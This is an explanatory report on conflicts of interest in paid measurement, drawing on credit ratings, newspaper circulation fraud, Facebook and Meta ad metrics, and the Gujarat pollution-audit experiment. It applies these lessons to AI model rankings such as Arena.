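Later studies concern structured debt, in which a bank pools thousands of loans and sells claims on the repayments in slices, called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first. If the top tranche makes up 70% of a deal, its owners lose nothing until losses exceed 30% of the pool. Issuers want the AAA tranche to be as large as possible because they pay the least interest on it.

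Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, tested whether agencies favoured issuers that gave them a lot of structured debt to rate. Their main sample has 672 deals from 1999 to 2011, mostly European, which give 1,404 pairs of a deal and an agency that rated it. Issuers differed in how evenly they split their business between agencies. Over the whole period, Royal Bank of Scotland gave S&P and Fitch the same volume of securities to rate, while Bank of America gave S&P 76% more than Fitch. This let Efing and Hau compare how different agencies treated the same issuer, which rules out the explanation that large issuers simply sold safer debt. They also adjusted for late payments on the underlying loans, guarantees and several other signs of risk.

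Efing and Hau converted each deal's ratings into the extra interest that investors normally demanded for debt with those ratings, which averaged 10 basis points. They calculated that an issuer that gave an agency about four times as much business got ratings that implied 41% less extra interest. That figure treats a change in a logarithm as a percentage. An exact conversion gives about 34%, which would save the issuer roughly $700,000 a year on a $2 billion deal. The link between business and better ratings was about 2.7 times as strong in the boom years of 2004 to 2006 as before the boom or after the crisis. It was also stronger for deals with many tranches, which are harder for outsiders to check.

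In the average deal that Moody's rated, 33% of the debt ranked below the AAA tranche and protected it from losses. For the 10% of issuers that brought Moody's the most business, the figure was 26%, even though borrowers in their loan pools fell behind on payments slightly more often.

Good ratings could still have brought in the business, rather than the reverse. An agency with a sincerely optimistic method would attract issuers, and its best customers would then have the best ratings even if it did them no favours. Efing and Hau count business from six months before a deal to six months after it, so they can't fully separate this explanation from favouritism. The distinction matters little to investors, because ratings are inflated either way when business goes to the most optimistic agency. It would matter to a regulator, because banning favours wouldn't stop inflation that came from sincere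 optimism.

### When an agency departed from its own model

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) uses one major agency's records on 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of bonds and loans cut into tranches. The records included both the size of the AAA tranche that the agency's own model supported and the size the agency approved.

The size of the AAA tranche the agency approved often differed from the size its model supported. In the 2009 version of the paper, Griffin and Tang report that 84% of the adjustments were upwards and that the average adjustment added 12.1% of the deal to the AAA tranche. Adjustments were largest in the fifth of CDOs with the smallest model-supported AAA tranches. For these CDOs, the model allowed 42.6% of the deal to be AAA, but the agency approved 69.4%. That cut the protection below the AAA tranche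 from 57% of the deal to 31%.

Factors that could justify overruling the model, such as the manager's experience, insurance and other safeguards, didn't explain the agency's adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. More than nine in ten AAA notes issued before April 2007 met the agency's default-rate standard for AA but not for AAA. Griffin and Tang estimate that without the adjustments and the looser default-rate standard, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB, eight steps lower.

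None of this evidence includes data on fees, so it shows that ratings were inflated but not why. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of Moody's and S&P, comes closer to an explanation. It finds that the two agencies typically approved AAA tranches of identical size, even though they often disagreed about a CDO's risks. Tranches that both had rated AAA were also more likely to default than those with a rating from only one. It seems more likely that each agency stretched its ratings to match the other's than that issuers merely picked the more favorable of two honest opinions, since a second AAA rating should then have indicated lower risk.

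### What a new competitor does

A third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study how S&P and Moody's responded. Where Fitch's share was one standard deviation (14 percentage points) higher, S&P and Moody's ratings were about 0.19 of a step higher, as if one company in five had moved up a step. Allowing for differences between individual companies reduced this to about one in nine and weakened the statistical evidence.

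The ratings also seemed to predict default less well. In one estimate, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Ratings shopping can't easily explain this, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States whether or not the issuer paid.

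The finding about rating levels has not held up well. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) used the same measure of competition but found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for hidden differences between industries that might affect both. Results for government debt are mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after the smaller agency DBRS did. The effect of competition probably depends on who the competitor is and what it competes on.

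Egan-Jones, a competitor of S&P, charged investors rather than issuers. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, Xia (2014) studied how S&P responded when Egan-Jones began to cover a company that S&P already rated. The data cover 588 companies between 1999 and 2011. S&P's ratings became about three times as responsive to changes in credit risk, according to the CFA Institute's digest of the study (2014). S&P appears to have reacted only when Egan-Jones gave a company a lower rating than S&P had, as one would expect if S&P feared looking too generous. However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and may have picked ones whose finances were about to attract more attention anyway.

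Charging investors doesn't guarantee better ratings. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared corporate ratings from Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with those from S&P and Fitch. S&P's were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. All three agencies rated much the same kind of debt, so differences between the agencies mattered at least as much as who paid them. Investors can also want inflated ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher interest. A fund allowed to hold only highly rated bonds earns more if a risky, high-interest bond gets a good rating. Egan-Jones may be most useful as a check on S&P, even if S&P is the better agency.

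### The mortgage ratings

The largest failure of issuer-paid ratings involved bonds backed by American home loans. Moody's gave its top rating to 42,625 of them between 2000 and 2007, according to public hearing figures reported in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. It gave 9,029 of those ratings in 2006 alone, more than 30 every working day. The 2006 ratings covered $869 billion of securities, and Moody's later downgraded 83% of them. Its revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2.26 billion in 2007.

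Moody's and S&P cut hundreds of ratings within days in July 2007. On a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or issued warnings on more than 6,300 mortgage bonds and 1,900 CDOs, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of a two-year US Senate subcommittee investigation. Investors who could hold only highly rated debt had to sell, and few people wanted to buy. The subcommittee called inaccurate AAA ratings "a key cause of the financial crisis", as HousingWire reported in *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*.

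The subcommittee also published internal emails. In 2003 a Moody's executive suggested a need to "refine our approach" because competitors were easing their standards to gain market share, according to a McClatchy report on Truthout. An S&P employee wrote in 2006 that colleagues relied so heavily on their largest issuers for revenue that they had developed "a kind of Stockholm syndrome". S&P also involved commercial staff in setting its criteria. A 2004 memo, which Efing and Hau quote from the Justice Department's later lawsuit, recommended consulting client relationship managers when analysts discussed changes.

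Emails like these are selective evidence because investigators search for the worst ones. An earlier review of more than two million emails by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, produced only a few embarrassing ones. The settlements are stronger evidence. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It didn't admit to breaking the law, but it acknowledged that decisions about testing and introducing updates to its CDO model had depended partly on how the updates would affect its business with issuers. Moody's agreed in January 2017 to pay almost $864 million over similar claims.

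### How much of the failure can payment explain?

Agencies that cared only about accuracy would also have got many of these ratings wrong. The rating agencies' models assumed that house prices wouldn't fall nationwide. In October 2008, S&P's president told Congress that "virtually no one" had anticipated what was happening. Lenders had relaxed their standards, and some borrowers and brokers had lied, so the data made the loans look safer than they were. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, concluded that the collapse of the housing bubble was "the spark that ignited a string of events".

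Regulation created demand for high ratings. Efing and Hau cite a count of at least 44 SEC rules that referred to ratings in June 2008. Banks and insurers had to hold less capital against highly rated debt, so they would want the AAA label even if they doubted the rating. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, listed weak oversight first among the causes in his testimony to the Senate, *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010). The subcommittee's list in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* includes inaccurate models, too few staff and pressure from investment banks, as well as the drive for market share.

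But honest error doesn't explain everything. It should have produced adjustments in both directions, whereas the agency that Griffin and Tang studied adjusted upwards five times out of six. Honest error also shouldn't depend on how much business an issuer brings. S&P's admission shows that a bad model can persist because of a commercial motive, since an agency that expects to lose customers by adopting a better model has a reason to keep using the old one.

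The size of the effect is much less certain. Jiang and colleagues found an effect of a fifth of a rating category, and Efing and Hau found 3 or 4 basis points. Neither is nearly enough to turn junk into AAA. But Efing and Hau compared good customers with lesser ones, so they would have missed any inflation that all customers received. Griffin and Tang estimate eight steps of inflation, which would matter a great deal, but nobody has established how many of those steps were due to fees.

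Comparing categories of debt doesn't settle it either. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study which found that structured debt was Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008 and defaulted unusually often for its ratings. But structured debt was also the newest and most complicated debt Moody's rated, so Moody's would probably have made more mistakes rating it whoever was paying.

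Defenders of the issuer-pays model can point out that the ratings still ranked debt by risk. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) reports that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, lower-rated debt defaulted more often over ten years. This did little to help pension funds, which had bought AAA debt because they expected almost none of it to default. But it suggests that issuer payments and bad models together damaged the ratings' absolute accuracy more than their ranking.

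The evidence indicates that payment by issuers pushed ratings up and probably delayed corrections that would have limited the damage. These payments can't explain the failure alone, because agencies had charged issuers for three decades without a similar one in corporate bonds.

### What changed after 2008

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an SEC office to inspect rating agencies every year. It required agencies to keep sales staff away from rating decisions and to publish how their past ratings had performed, and it told federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. It still let issuers choose and pay their agencies. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Senate subcommittee wanted the SEC to go further and rank the agencies by accuracy. The SEC hasn't done so.

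Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker made the most radical proposal. Issuers of structured debt would still have paid for an initial rating, but a board made up mostly of investors would have chosen the agency. Agencies couldn't have won this work by giving generous ratings, and the board could have assigned more of it to agencies with good records. The Senate approved the plan 64 to 35 in May 2010, but the final act replaced it with a study. The SEC completed the study in December 2012 and then held a public discussion. It never set up the board, so no one knows how well the plan would have worked for ratings. A similar arrangement did make pollution audits more accurate in the Indian state of Gujarat.

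The SEC tried to get some of the same benefit from voluntary checks. Under a rule that took effect in 2010, an issuer that hires one agency to rate structured debt must give other agencies access to the information it gives the hired one, so that they can publish unpaid ratings. Few agencies have done so. Rating a complicated deal is expensive, and an agency that publishes a critical rating unpaid may lose paid work from that issuer later.

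Evidence on the reforms' effects is mixed at best. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found in 2015 that agencies gave companies lower ratings after Dodd-Frank but issued more false warnings, and that investors learned less from their downgrades. Agencies seem to have protected themselves from blame, which did not necessarily make their ratings more accurate. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

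Even after Dodd-Frank passed in 2010, at least one agency loosened its rating method to win business, according to the SEC. The SEC found that S&P had done this in 2011 for bonds backed by commercial property and hadn't told investors. In January 2015, S&P paid more than $77 million to settle charges by the SEC and two states, most of which concerned such bonds. S&P neither admitted nor denied the findings, but it agreed not to rate that type of bond for a year.

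### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Model developers resemble issuers of structured debt in some important ways. A few large developers provide much of an evaluator's revenue, return with new models every few months, and can take their money to another evaluator. They also control who can test a model before its release, just as structured-debt issuers could withhold information that a rating agency needed.

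After release, a model is more like a corporate bond. Anyone can test it, so the developer can't keep unfavorable results from being published. Becker and Milbourn cite several studies that looked for ratings shopping in corporate bonds and found little or none. If AI evaluation follows the same pattern, scores from private testing deserve more suspicion than scores for models that anyone can use.

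| | Issuer-paid bond ratings | Arena's public ranking |
|---|---|---|
| What the rated party pays for | The published rating | Private tests and data; a public place is free |
| What readers pay | Nothing | Nothing |
| Can buyers test the product first? | No | Yes, on their own tasks |
| Rules that require a good score | Many in 2008, fewer now | Few |
| Event that exposes a wrong score | Default | Nothing comparable |
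| Effect of inflating every score equally | Investors underestimate risk | None |

Jiang and colleagues' finding applies poorly to Arena, because developers pay for tests whatever the result. Efing and Hau's applies better, because Arena also has large customers to lose and their finding concerns differences between customers. Arena's scores have meaning only relative to each other, so those differences matter, but general inflation of the kind that ruined AAA ratings can't happen there.

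AI buyers can test a product before choosing it, which bond investors could not do. A company choosing a model for customer service can run two candidates on 500 old enquiries and read the answers. A misleading ranking may leave it with a poor shortlist, but it can discover that a model is bad without waiting ten years. Testing protects only people who are choosing a model for a task. Journalists, investors in AI companies and traders who bet on the ranking act on the published position, and they couldn't check that position by trying the model.

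The lack of regulation also reduces the pressure to inflate Arena scores. Buyers of mortgage bonds sometimes wanted an inflated rating because regulations let them hold less capital against highly rated bonds, and Fazeli's result suggests that such rules can corrupt a rating agency even when investors pay it. A company that buys access to a model gains nothing from an inflated Arena score. That would change if governments or large customers required a minimum score, because a purchasing manager who already preferred one model would then want it to pass.

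Bond defaults eventually gave investors, prosecutors and economists something to check the ratings against, although defaults come slowly and many bonds run for ten or twenty years. AI evaluation has only a partial substitute. Programs can check results in programming and mathematics, but nobody could repeat Becker and Milbourn's default test on Arena's votes.

Jiang and colleagues' method doesn't need data on defaults, so researchers could try something similar with Arena, which began selling evaluations in September 2025, much as S&P began charging bond issuers in July 1974. They could compare Arena's ranking with one whose funding didn't change, and check whether developers rose on Arena relative to the other ranking after becoming its customers, while other developers didn't. They would need to know who the customers were and when they started paying, and they would have far fewer models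 to study than Jiang and colleagues had bonds.

A rise would also be harder to interpret than it was for S&P. Paying for a rating didn't make a company more likely to repay its bonds, but a developer that pays Arena receives data that can help its next model win votes. To distinguish the effect of that data from favouritism, researchers could show a sample of the same anonymous answers to voters recruited elsewhere. If those voters preferred the customers' models by the same margin, Arena's scores would reflect the answers, and the advantage would have come from the data the developers bought.

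## How reliable were audience figures when larger ones brought in more money?

Newspapers, broadcasters and websites charge advertisers by the size of the audience. Arena's charges for tests are more like this than like credit rating agencies' fees for a grade, because the price rises with a count. Many advertisers pay a set rate per thousand views. At $20 per thousand, an audience of 500,000 costs $10,000, and a publisher that overstates the figure as 600,000 collects another $2,000.

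People in advertising call audience figures a currency because buyers and sellers use the same number to agree on a price. If every publisher overstated its audience by 20% and advertisers knew it, advertisers would offer less per thousand people and nobody would gain. A publisher profits by overstating more than advertisers expect, or more than its rivals do.

### Newspapers nobody had bought

In 2004 four American newspapers admitted that they had overstated their circulation. The best-documented case is Newsday, a Long Island daily then owned by the Tribune Company. It first admitted overstating its weekday circulation by about 40,000 copies, or 7%, according to Slate (2004). The Audit Bureau of Circulations, a non-profit body that checks publishers' figures, then recounted the year to September 2003 and telephoned subscribers. MediaPost's *Long-Awaited Audit Shows Major Discrepancies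 In Newsday Circulation* puts the overstatement at 97,783 copies a day. Newsday had reported about 580,000 and sold about 482,000, so its reported figure was 20% too high.

The Justice Department's *Nine Former Employees and Contractors of Newsday and Hoy Plead Guilty* (2006) describes one way Newsday inflated its circulation. A distributor took up to 30,000 copies every weekday for shops on Long Island, and Newsday reported almost all of them as sold, though the shops never sold more than 7,000. When the bureau's auditors began asking questions in early 2004, Newsday managers invited them to watch sales at the shops, then sent employees to pose as customers and buy up the papers.

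An investigation by the Chicago Sun-Times's owner found that the paper had overstated its weekday circulation by an average of 2,814 copies in the year to March 1997 and 50,191 by March 2003, according to MediaPost's *Hollinger Discloses More Newspaper Circ 'Inflation,' Sets $27 Million Ad Comp Plan*. Staff hid some of the returned unsold copies and used money from recycling to buy papers through a charity scheme for schools. Such a fraud is hard to stop because a return to honest figures would look like a sudden loss of readers.

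The Dallas Morning News overstated its circulation by much less, 1.5% on weekdays and 5% on Sundays. The error came mostly from a 1999 change in how the paper counted returned copies, according to MediaPost's *More Bad Circ News* (2004).

Money almost certainly caused the false figures at Newsday and its Spanish-language sister paper Hoy. Nine former employees and contractors pleaded guilty to a scheme to inflate circulation so that advertisers would buy space. The SEC (2006) found that staff had invented sales to meet the publishers' ambitious targets. The Justice Department's *Newsday and Hoy Agree to Resolve Criminal Inquiry* (2007) reports that the two papers admitted responsibility, forfeited $15 million and had repaid advertisers about $83 million by December 2007. This is more direct proof of cause than the bond studies offer, although four newspapers are too few to establish how common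 such fraud was.

### Facebook's three-second error

Facebook told advertisers how long people watched their videos on average. It had defined this as total viewing time divided by the number of people who had played the video, but it calculated something else, as it admitted in a post quoted in ITPro's *Facebook overestimates time people spend watching videos*. Gibbs Law Group's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval and to Direct Notice of Settlement* (2019), a filing for advertisers who sued, gives the formula that Facebook actually used:

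reported average = total seconds watched / plays of three seconds or more

Suppose ten people start a video. Four scroll past after one second, and six watch for ten seconds. Together they watch for 64 seconds, so the correct average is 6.4 seconds. Facebook's formula left the four short plays out of the denominator but kept their four seconds in the numerator. It would have reported 64/6, or about 10.7 seconds, which is 67% too high and longer than anyone watched. Leaving the short plays out of both the numerator and the denominator would have given ten seconds, a correct average for the people who stayed.

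When one divides the reported average by the correct one, the seconds cancel out:

reported / correct = all plays / plays of three seconds or more

The size of the error therefore depended only on how many people left early. Facebook told the ad-buying agency Publicis that its averages were probably 60% to 80% too high (Toh, 2016, *Why Facebook's Ad Buyers Are Not Happy Right Now*), which implies that 38% to 44% of plays ended within three seconds. The advertisers later alleged an overstatement of 150% to 900% (Fortune, 2018), which would require 60% to 90% of plays to end that early. Both ranges could be right for different ads, since people abandon some much sooner than others.

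The formula flattered the ads that people abandoned most. Here are two invented ones:

| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Plays | 100 | 100 |
| People who leave after one second | 80 | 20 |
| People who stay, and for how long | 20, for 15 seconds | 80, for 10 seconds |
| Correct average | 3.8 seconds | 8.2 seconds |
| Average by Facebook's formula | 19 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

Ad A appears to hold people's attention almost twice as long as Ad B, but it actually holds their attention less than half as long. An advertiser could have corrected the averages if they were all known to be 70% too high, but this error could also put ads in the wrong order.

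Facebook disclosed the error itself. It corrected the formula, renamed the metric and pointed out that the mistake hadn't affected billing. The advertisers argued that the mistake had affected their spending, because they would pay more for ads that people seemed to watch for longer. They also alleged that Facebook had known about the problem since January 2015, though in a later filing they dated the error from February. Facebook maintained that it had made an innocent mistake and fixed it soon after finding it.

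Facebook agreed to pay $40 million to settle a case covering more than a million advertisers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement in June 2020 in its *Order and Judgment Granting Motion for Final Approval of Class Settlement*. After $12 million in lawyers' fees, this left an average of less than $30 per advertiser.

The settlement didn't establish whether anyone at Facebook had tolerated the error on purpose. Even if nobody had, the incentive to earn revenue could have helped the error persist. Facebook's sales staff would probably have complained within weeks if a mistake had cut reported viewing times by 40%, but they had little reason to question figures that helped them sell.

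### Accounts counted as people

Advertisers sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over "Potential Reach", a number it showed them before they bought ads. Meta described the number as an estimate of how many people an ad could reach, but it was a count of accounts. Accounts always outnumbered people because businesses and clubs have accounts, some people have several, and bots create fake ones, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *DZ Reserve v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). The court allowed advertisers to seek damages as a group. It didn't decide whether Meta had committed fraud, and the two sides still dispute the size of the gap between accounts and people.

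A competitor helped expose the problem early on. In 2017 the Video Advertising Bureau, which represents television companies, compared Facebook's audience estimates with census figures. According to MediaPost's *Advertisers Battle '11th-Hour' Meta Arbitration Bid*, some estimates for US states were higher than the states' populations. Advertisers couldn't have noticed this from Facebook's numbers alone.

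The advertisers' lawyers have given very different figures for the overstatement. Cohen Milstein's *Plaintiffs' Trial Brief* (2025) puts it at 10% or more for every advertiser and about 50% on average worldwide. The firm's web page on the case, *Facebook User Reach Litigation*, says it may be 200% to 400%. The trial brief is probably more reliable, because its experts worked from Meta's internal documents.

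The brief also quotes messages between Meta employees. Meta considered a model that would have reduced the overstatement, but rejected it after an objection that the "revenue impact" would be severe. The product manager replied to the objection that this was "revenue we should have never made". If this account is fair, Meta had a commercial reason to leave a known error in place, much as S&P had with its CDO model. But the advertisers' lawyers chose these quotations for a trial, and a jury might read them differently in context.

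Meta argues that advertisers pay for the clicks or views their ads receive, regardless of potential reach, and that it labelled the potential reach figure as an estimate. The advertisers reply that a larger apparent audience led them to set larger budgets, which raised prices for everyone in Meta's ad auctions. A jury was due to hear the case in October 2025, but Meta asked to move most of the claims to private arbitration. The judge refused in December, according to Courthouse News' *Meta stab at arbitration misses in long-running class action over ad reach* (2025). The advertisers have since been opposing Meta's appeal.

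### When another company does the counting

An outside measurement company has no audience of its own to sell. Nielsen, which measures television audiences in the United States, installs meters in a sample of homes and sells the figures to networks, advertisers and agencies. Networks want high figures and advertisers want low ones, so each side has a reason to look for errors that favour the other.

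Nielsen stopped visiting many of the homes in its sample during the pandemic, and the sample got worse. Television networks complained that Nielsen was missing viewers. The Media Rating Council, an industry body that audits audience measurement, agreed and estimated that Nielsen had undercounted viewing by adults under 50 by up to about 6% in February 2021. The council suspended its accreditation of Nielsen's national ratings that September and restored it in April 2023.

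Poor upkeep of the sample explains this error better than a wish to please customers does, because the error hurt the networks, which are among Nielsen's largest customers. Networks and advertisers still used Nielsen's ratings for most of their deals during the suspension, since they had no other figures that both sides accepted. A company with few rivals may therefore keep most of its business after losing official approval, which weakens the argument that reputation will keep it accurate.

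Online advertisers also pay companies such as DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and HUMAN Security to detect automated visitors, or bots. In March 2025 Adalytics, a company that analyses where ads appear, reported that ads from thousands of brands had been shown to bots. In one case, the US Navy's ads reached bots in Google data centres even though the ads' code contained a reference to DoubleVerify's bot avoidance service. Many of the bots identified themselves as bots and were on a list that the industry maintains. Industry sources told AdExchanger that this kind of traffic is among the easiest to spot.

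DoubleVerify's *Response to Adalytics' March 28 GIVT Report* calls the findings "inaccurate and misleading". DoubleVerify says it blocks disguised bots before an advertiser bids for the space and, after the ad has run, filters out bots that identify themselves. According to Campaign Asia, DoubleVerify says this follows the Media Rating Council's standards and denies that advertisers pay for those views. It also accuses Adalytics of using a biased method to promote its own services.

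Both companies could be partly right. Proof that an ad reached a bot doesn't show whether the advertiser ultimately paid for it. Researchers could find out by matching records of individual ads with the final invoices. Even if DoubleVerify removed every bot view from the bill, a customer who paid extra to avoid bots might reasonably have expected it to block the obvious ones.

DoubleVerify's main fees rise with the number of ads it measures, so its revenue depends on activity, as Arena's does. The evidence doesn't show that this made it less careful. Adalytics also has a commercial interest, since it gains customers when advertisers stop trusting the larger companies.

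### What the industry's own checks catch

Advertisers have tried to protect themselves by joining the bodies that check the figures. In 2004 the Audit Bureau of Circulations' 36-member board included publishers, advertising agencies and large advertisers such as Target and Pfizer. Publishers paid for the audits. The Media Rating Council has a similar mix of members, whose dues fund it, while the companies it accredits pay for audits by independent accountants.

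Seats on the bureau's board didn't stop it from loosening its rules. In 2001, it lowered the minimum price at which a copy counted as "paid" circulation from half the full price to a quarter. By early 2004, deeply discounted copies made up 15.5% of Newsday's paid circulation. Publishers could also leave any number of days with bad weather or production problems out of their average, and Newsday left out 31 days in one year. If sales were 20% lower on 31 of 310 days, leaving those days out would raise the average by about 2%.

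Slate's column treats all this as evaluator capture, but it doesn't really explain why advertisers accepted rules that cost them money, beyond suggesting that they had too much invested in the existing system. Marketing managers who had already bought the space may also have preferred not to tell their bosses they had overpaid.

The bureau was worse at catching deliberate lies. It doesn't seem to have uncovered any of the four cases. Newsday's problems came to light around the time advertisers sued the paper, and a new publisher at the Sun-Times noticed that sales revenue didn't match the claimed circulation. A bureau executive conceded that "if there is a real concerted effort to cheat, it can work". The bureau's audits relied heavily on records and answers from the people it was auditing.

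The bureau was stricter once the papers had confessed. It audited Newsday, Hoy and the Sun-Times every six months for two years and left their figures out of its reports for one year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit Board Censures Newsday, Sun-Times*. Poynter's *Ignoring the Elephant in Newspaperland* points out that the newspaper industry's next summary of circulation trends didn't mention that the four offending papers were missing. Their exclusion removed some of the steepest falls from the industry's average.

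Shared definitions help with a different problem, which is that companies choose whatever count suits them. In 2015 Facebook counted a video view after three seconds and YouTube after 30, according to Fortune (2015), so their totals weren't comparable. Under the Media Rating Council's standard, a video ad is viewable if at least half of it is on screen for two seconds in a row. This makes counts comparable, but two seconds on a screen is weak evidence that anyone watched. A common definition also wouldn't have prevented Facebook's error, because Facebook had a sensible definition and didn't follow it.

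### Are votes like views?

In *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, Asplund likens Arena to Nielsen because Arena collects users' preferences and sells the combined results to model developers. The comparison fits in that both companies sell information about what a crowd likes, but Arena charges by volume, while Nielsen doesn't earn more when it counts more viewers.

That makes Arena's bills look more like a newspaper's. If a developer orders 10,000 battles and bots voting at random decide 1,000 of them, the developer pays for 1,000 battles that provide no information about its model, and it cannot detect this from the votes alone. The circulation frauds are a good reason to watch for this kind of padding, though there is no evidence that Arena has billed customers for votes it knew to be false.

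The newspaper frauds are much weaker evidence about whether a platform ranks the right model first. Publishers gained directly from each invented reader because advertisers were paying for readers, whereas developers are paying for information, which false votes make less reliable. Adding false votes at random also favours no particular developer. To move one model up, an operator would have to falsify particular votes or choose a method that suits that model, and nobody in the newspaper cases had a reason to do anything similar.

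Meta's confusion of accounts with people could matter to arenas in a less obvious way. Ten votes by one person contain less information than ten votes by different people, because one person's tastes carry over from vote to vote. If each person casts m votes with a correlation of ρ between them, n votes are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 people casting ten votes each and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 votes are worth about 5,300. The standard error of the gap between two evenly matched models would be 4.8 rating points, while an operator that treated every vote as independent would report 3.5. Honest votes from a small group of enthusiasts can therefore make a ranking look more precise than it is.

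The closest parallel to Facebook's error is in ratings of single agents, where some users leave without giving a verdict. Suppose two agents each handle 100 sessions. For the first, 50 users give a verdict and 40 approve, a rate of 80%. For the second, 80 users give a verdict and 56 approve, a rate of 70%. If the silent users mostly left because the agent had failed, the second agent did better, with 56 satisfied users to the first one's 40. Side-by-side battles are less prone to this error because when a user leaves without voting, neither model is counted. An operator could check for the error by asking a random sample of silent users whether the agent had done the job.

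Audience totals also help companies raise money. Tribune repeated its inflated circulation figures in reports to shareholders, and Arena cites its totals of votes and conversations as evidence of growth. Arena's totals may well be correct, but no established industry body audits them or defines what counts as a conversation. Advertisers had seats on the newspaper bureau's board and could sue when they had overpaid. Companies that choose a model from Arena's free ranking have paid Arena nothing, so they would find it much harder to recover any money they lose by relying on it.

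## Which payment and disclosure rules make accuracy pay?

The best evidence on how to pay for honest measurement comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state requires many of its dirtier factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report it to the regulator. The factories normally choose and pay their auditors, much as bond issuers choose and pay rating agencies. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which about half of the factories studied could no longer choose or pay their own auditors.

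Under the old system's strict rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably making up some of their readings.

### The Gujarat experiment

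The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system. It changed four things.

| Change | How it worked | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers chose each plant's auditor | Plants could give repeat work to lenient auditors |
| Fixed pay from a central pool | 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the result | Plants could pay too little for real measurements, or pay only for good results |
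| Re-checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, usually within two weeks | Auditors could keep the fee and invent the readings |
| Accuracy bonus, in the second year only | 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter | Careful and careless auditors would earn the same |

At plants that stayed under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings exceeded the limit for airborne particles. The engineering colleges also checked a sample of these plants and found that 59% of readings exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of readings at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

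The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with the 14% the colleges found there. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator rarely used its harshest penalties on plants slightly over the limit, but it usually threatened to close plants that exceeded the limit more than tenfold, or cut off their power. Accurate reports therefore mattered most for the dirtiest plants. A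 few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces the estimate by a third or more.

The plants got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. There were too few plants to test the changes separately, and some probably wouldn't work alone. Without random assignment, for example, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor work, even with occasional re-checks.

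The bonus was the only part of the new system introduced later. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants, after falling during the first year. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that the bonus helped. But all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed at those plants could have caused the rise.

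The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost an extra $1,300 per plant and that the reduction in pollution was worth $7,300 per plant. Two years is too short to rule out that auditors would eventually have learned to collude with the colleges.

### What would carry over to AI

Random re-checks would probably do the most to make AI rankings accurate at the least cost, because they make an operator more likely to be caught granting favours. If outsiders catch 1% of favours, the operator's loss from being caught must be more than a hundred times its gain from each favour to keep it honest. If another evaluator re-checks a random 20% of results and always notices a favour, the loss only has to be more than five times the gain.

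A re-check would miss small favours. In November, 26 points separated first place from tenth on Arena. A separate group of voters would need about 700 head-to-head battles for that gap to reach two standard errors. At four minutes per battle, that is about 48 hours of work. For the two-point gap between third and fourth place, they would need about 120,000 battles and 8,000 hours. Re-checks would therefore be practical for errors large enough to matter to a buyer, but would take far too much work for the small ones that decide headlines and bets.

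Accuracy bonuses require a standard to measure accuracy against. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges used the same methods to sample the same chimneys and waste pipes. Software could provide a similar check on AI evaluators in mathematics and programming. On a writing test, a bonus for agreeing with a second panel of judges would reward evaluators for copying that panel's tastes. The Gujarat bonus formula averaged errors across pollutants, so a reading that was too low could cancel out one that was too high.

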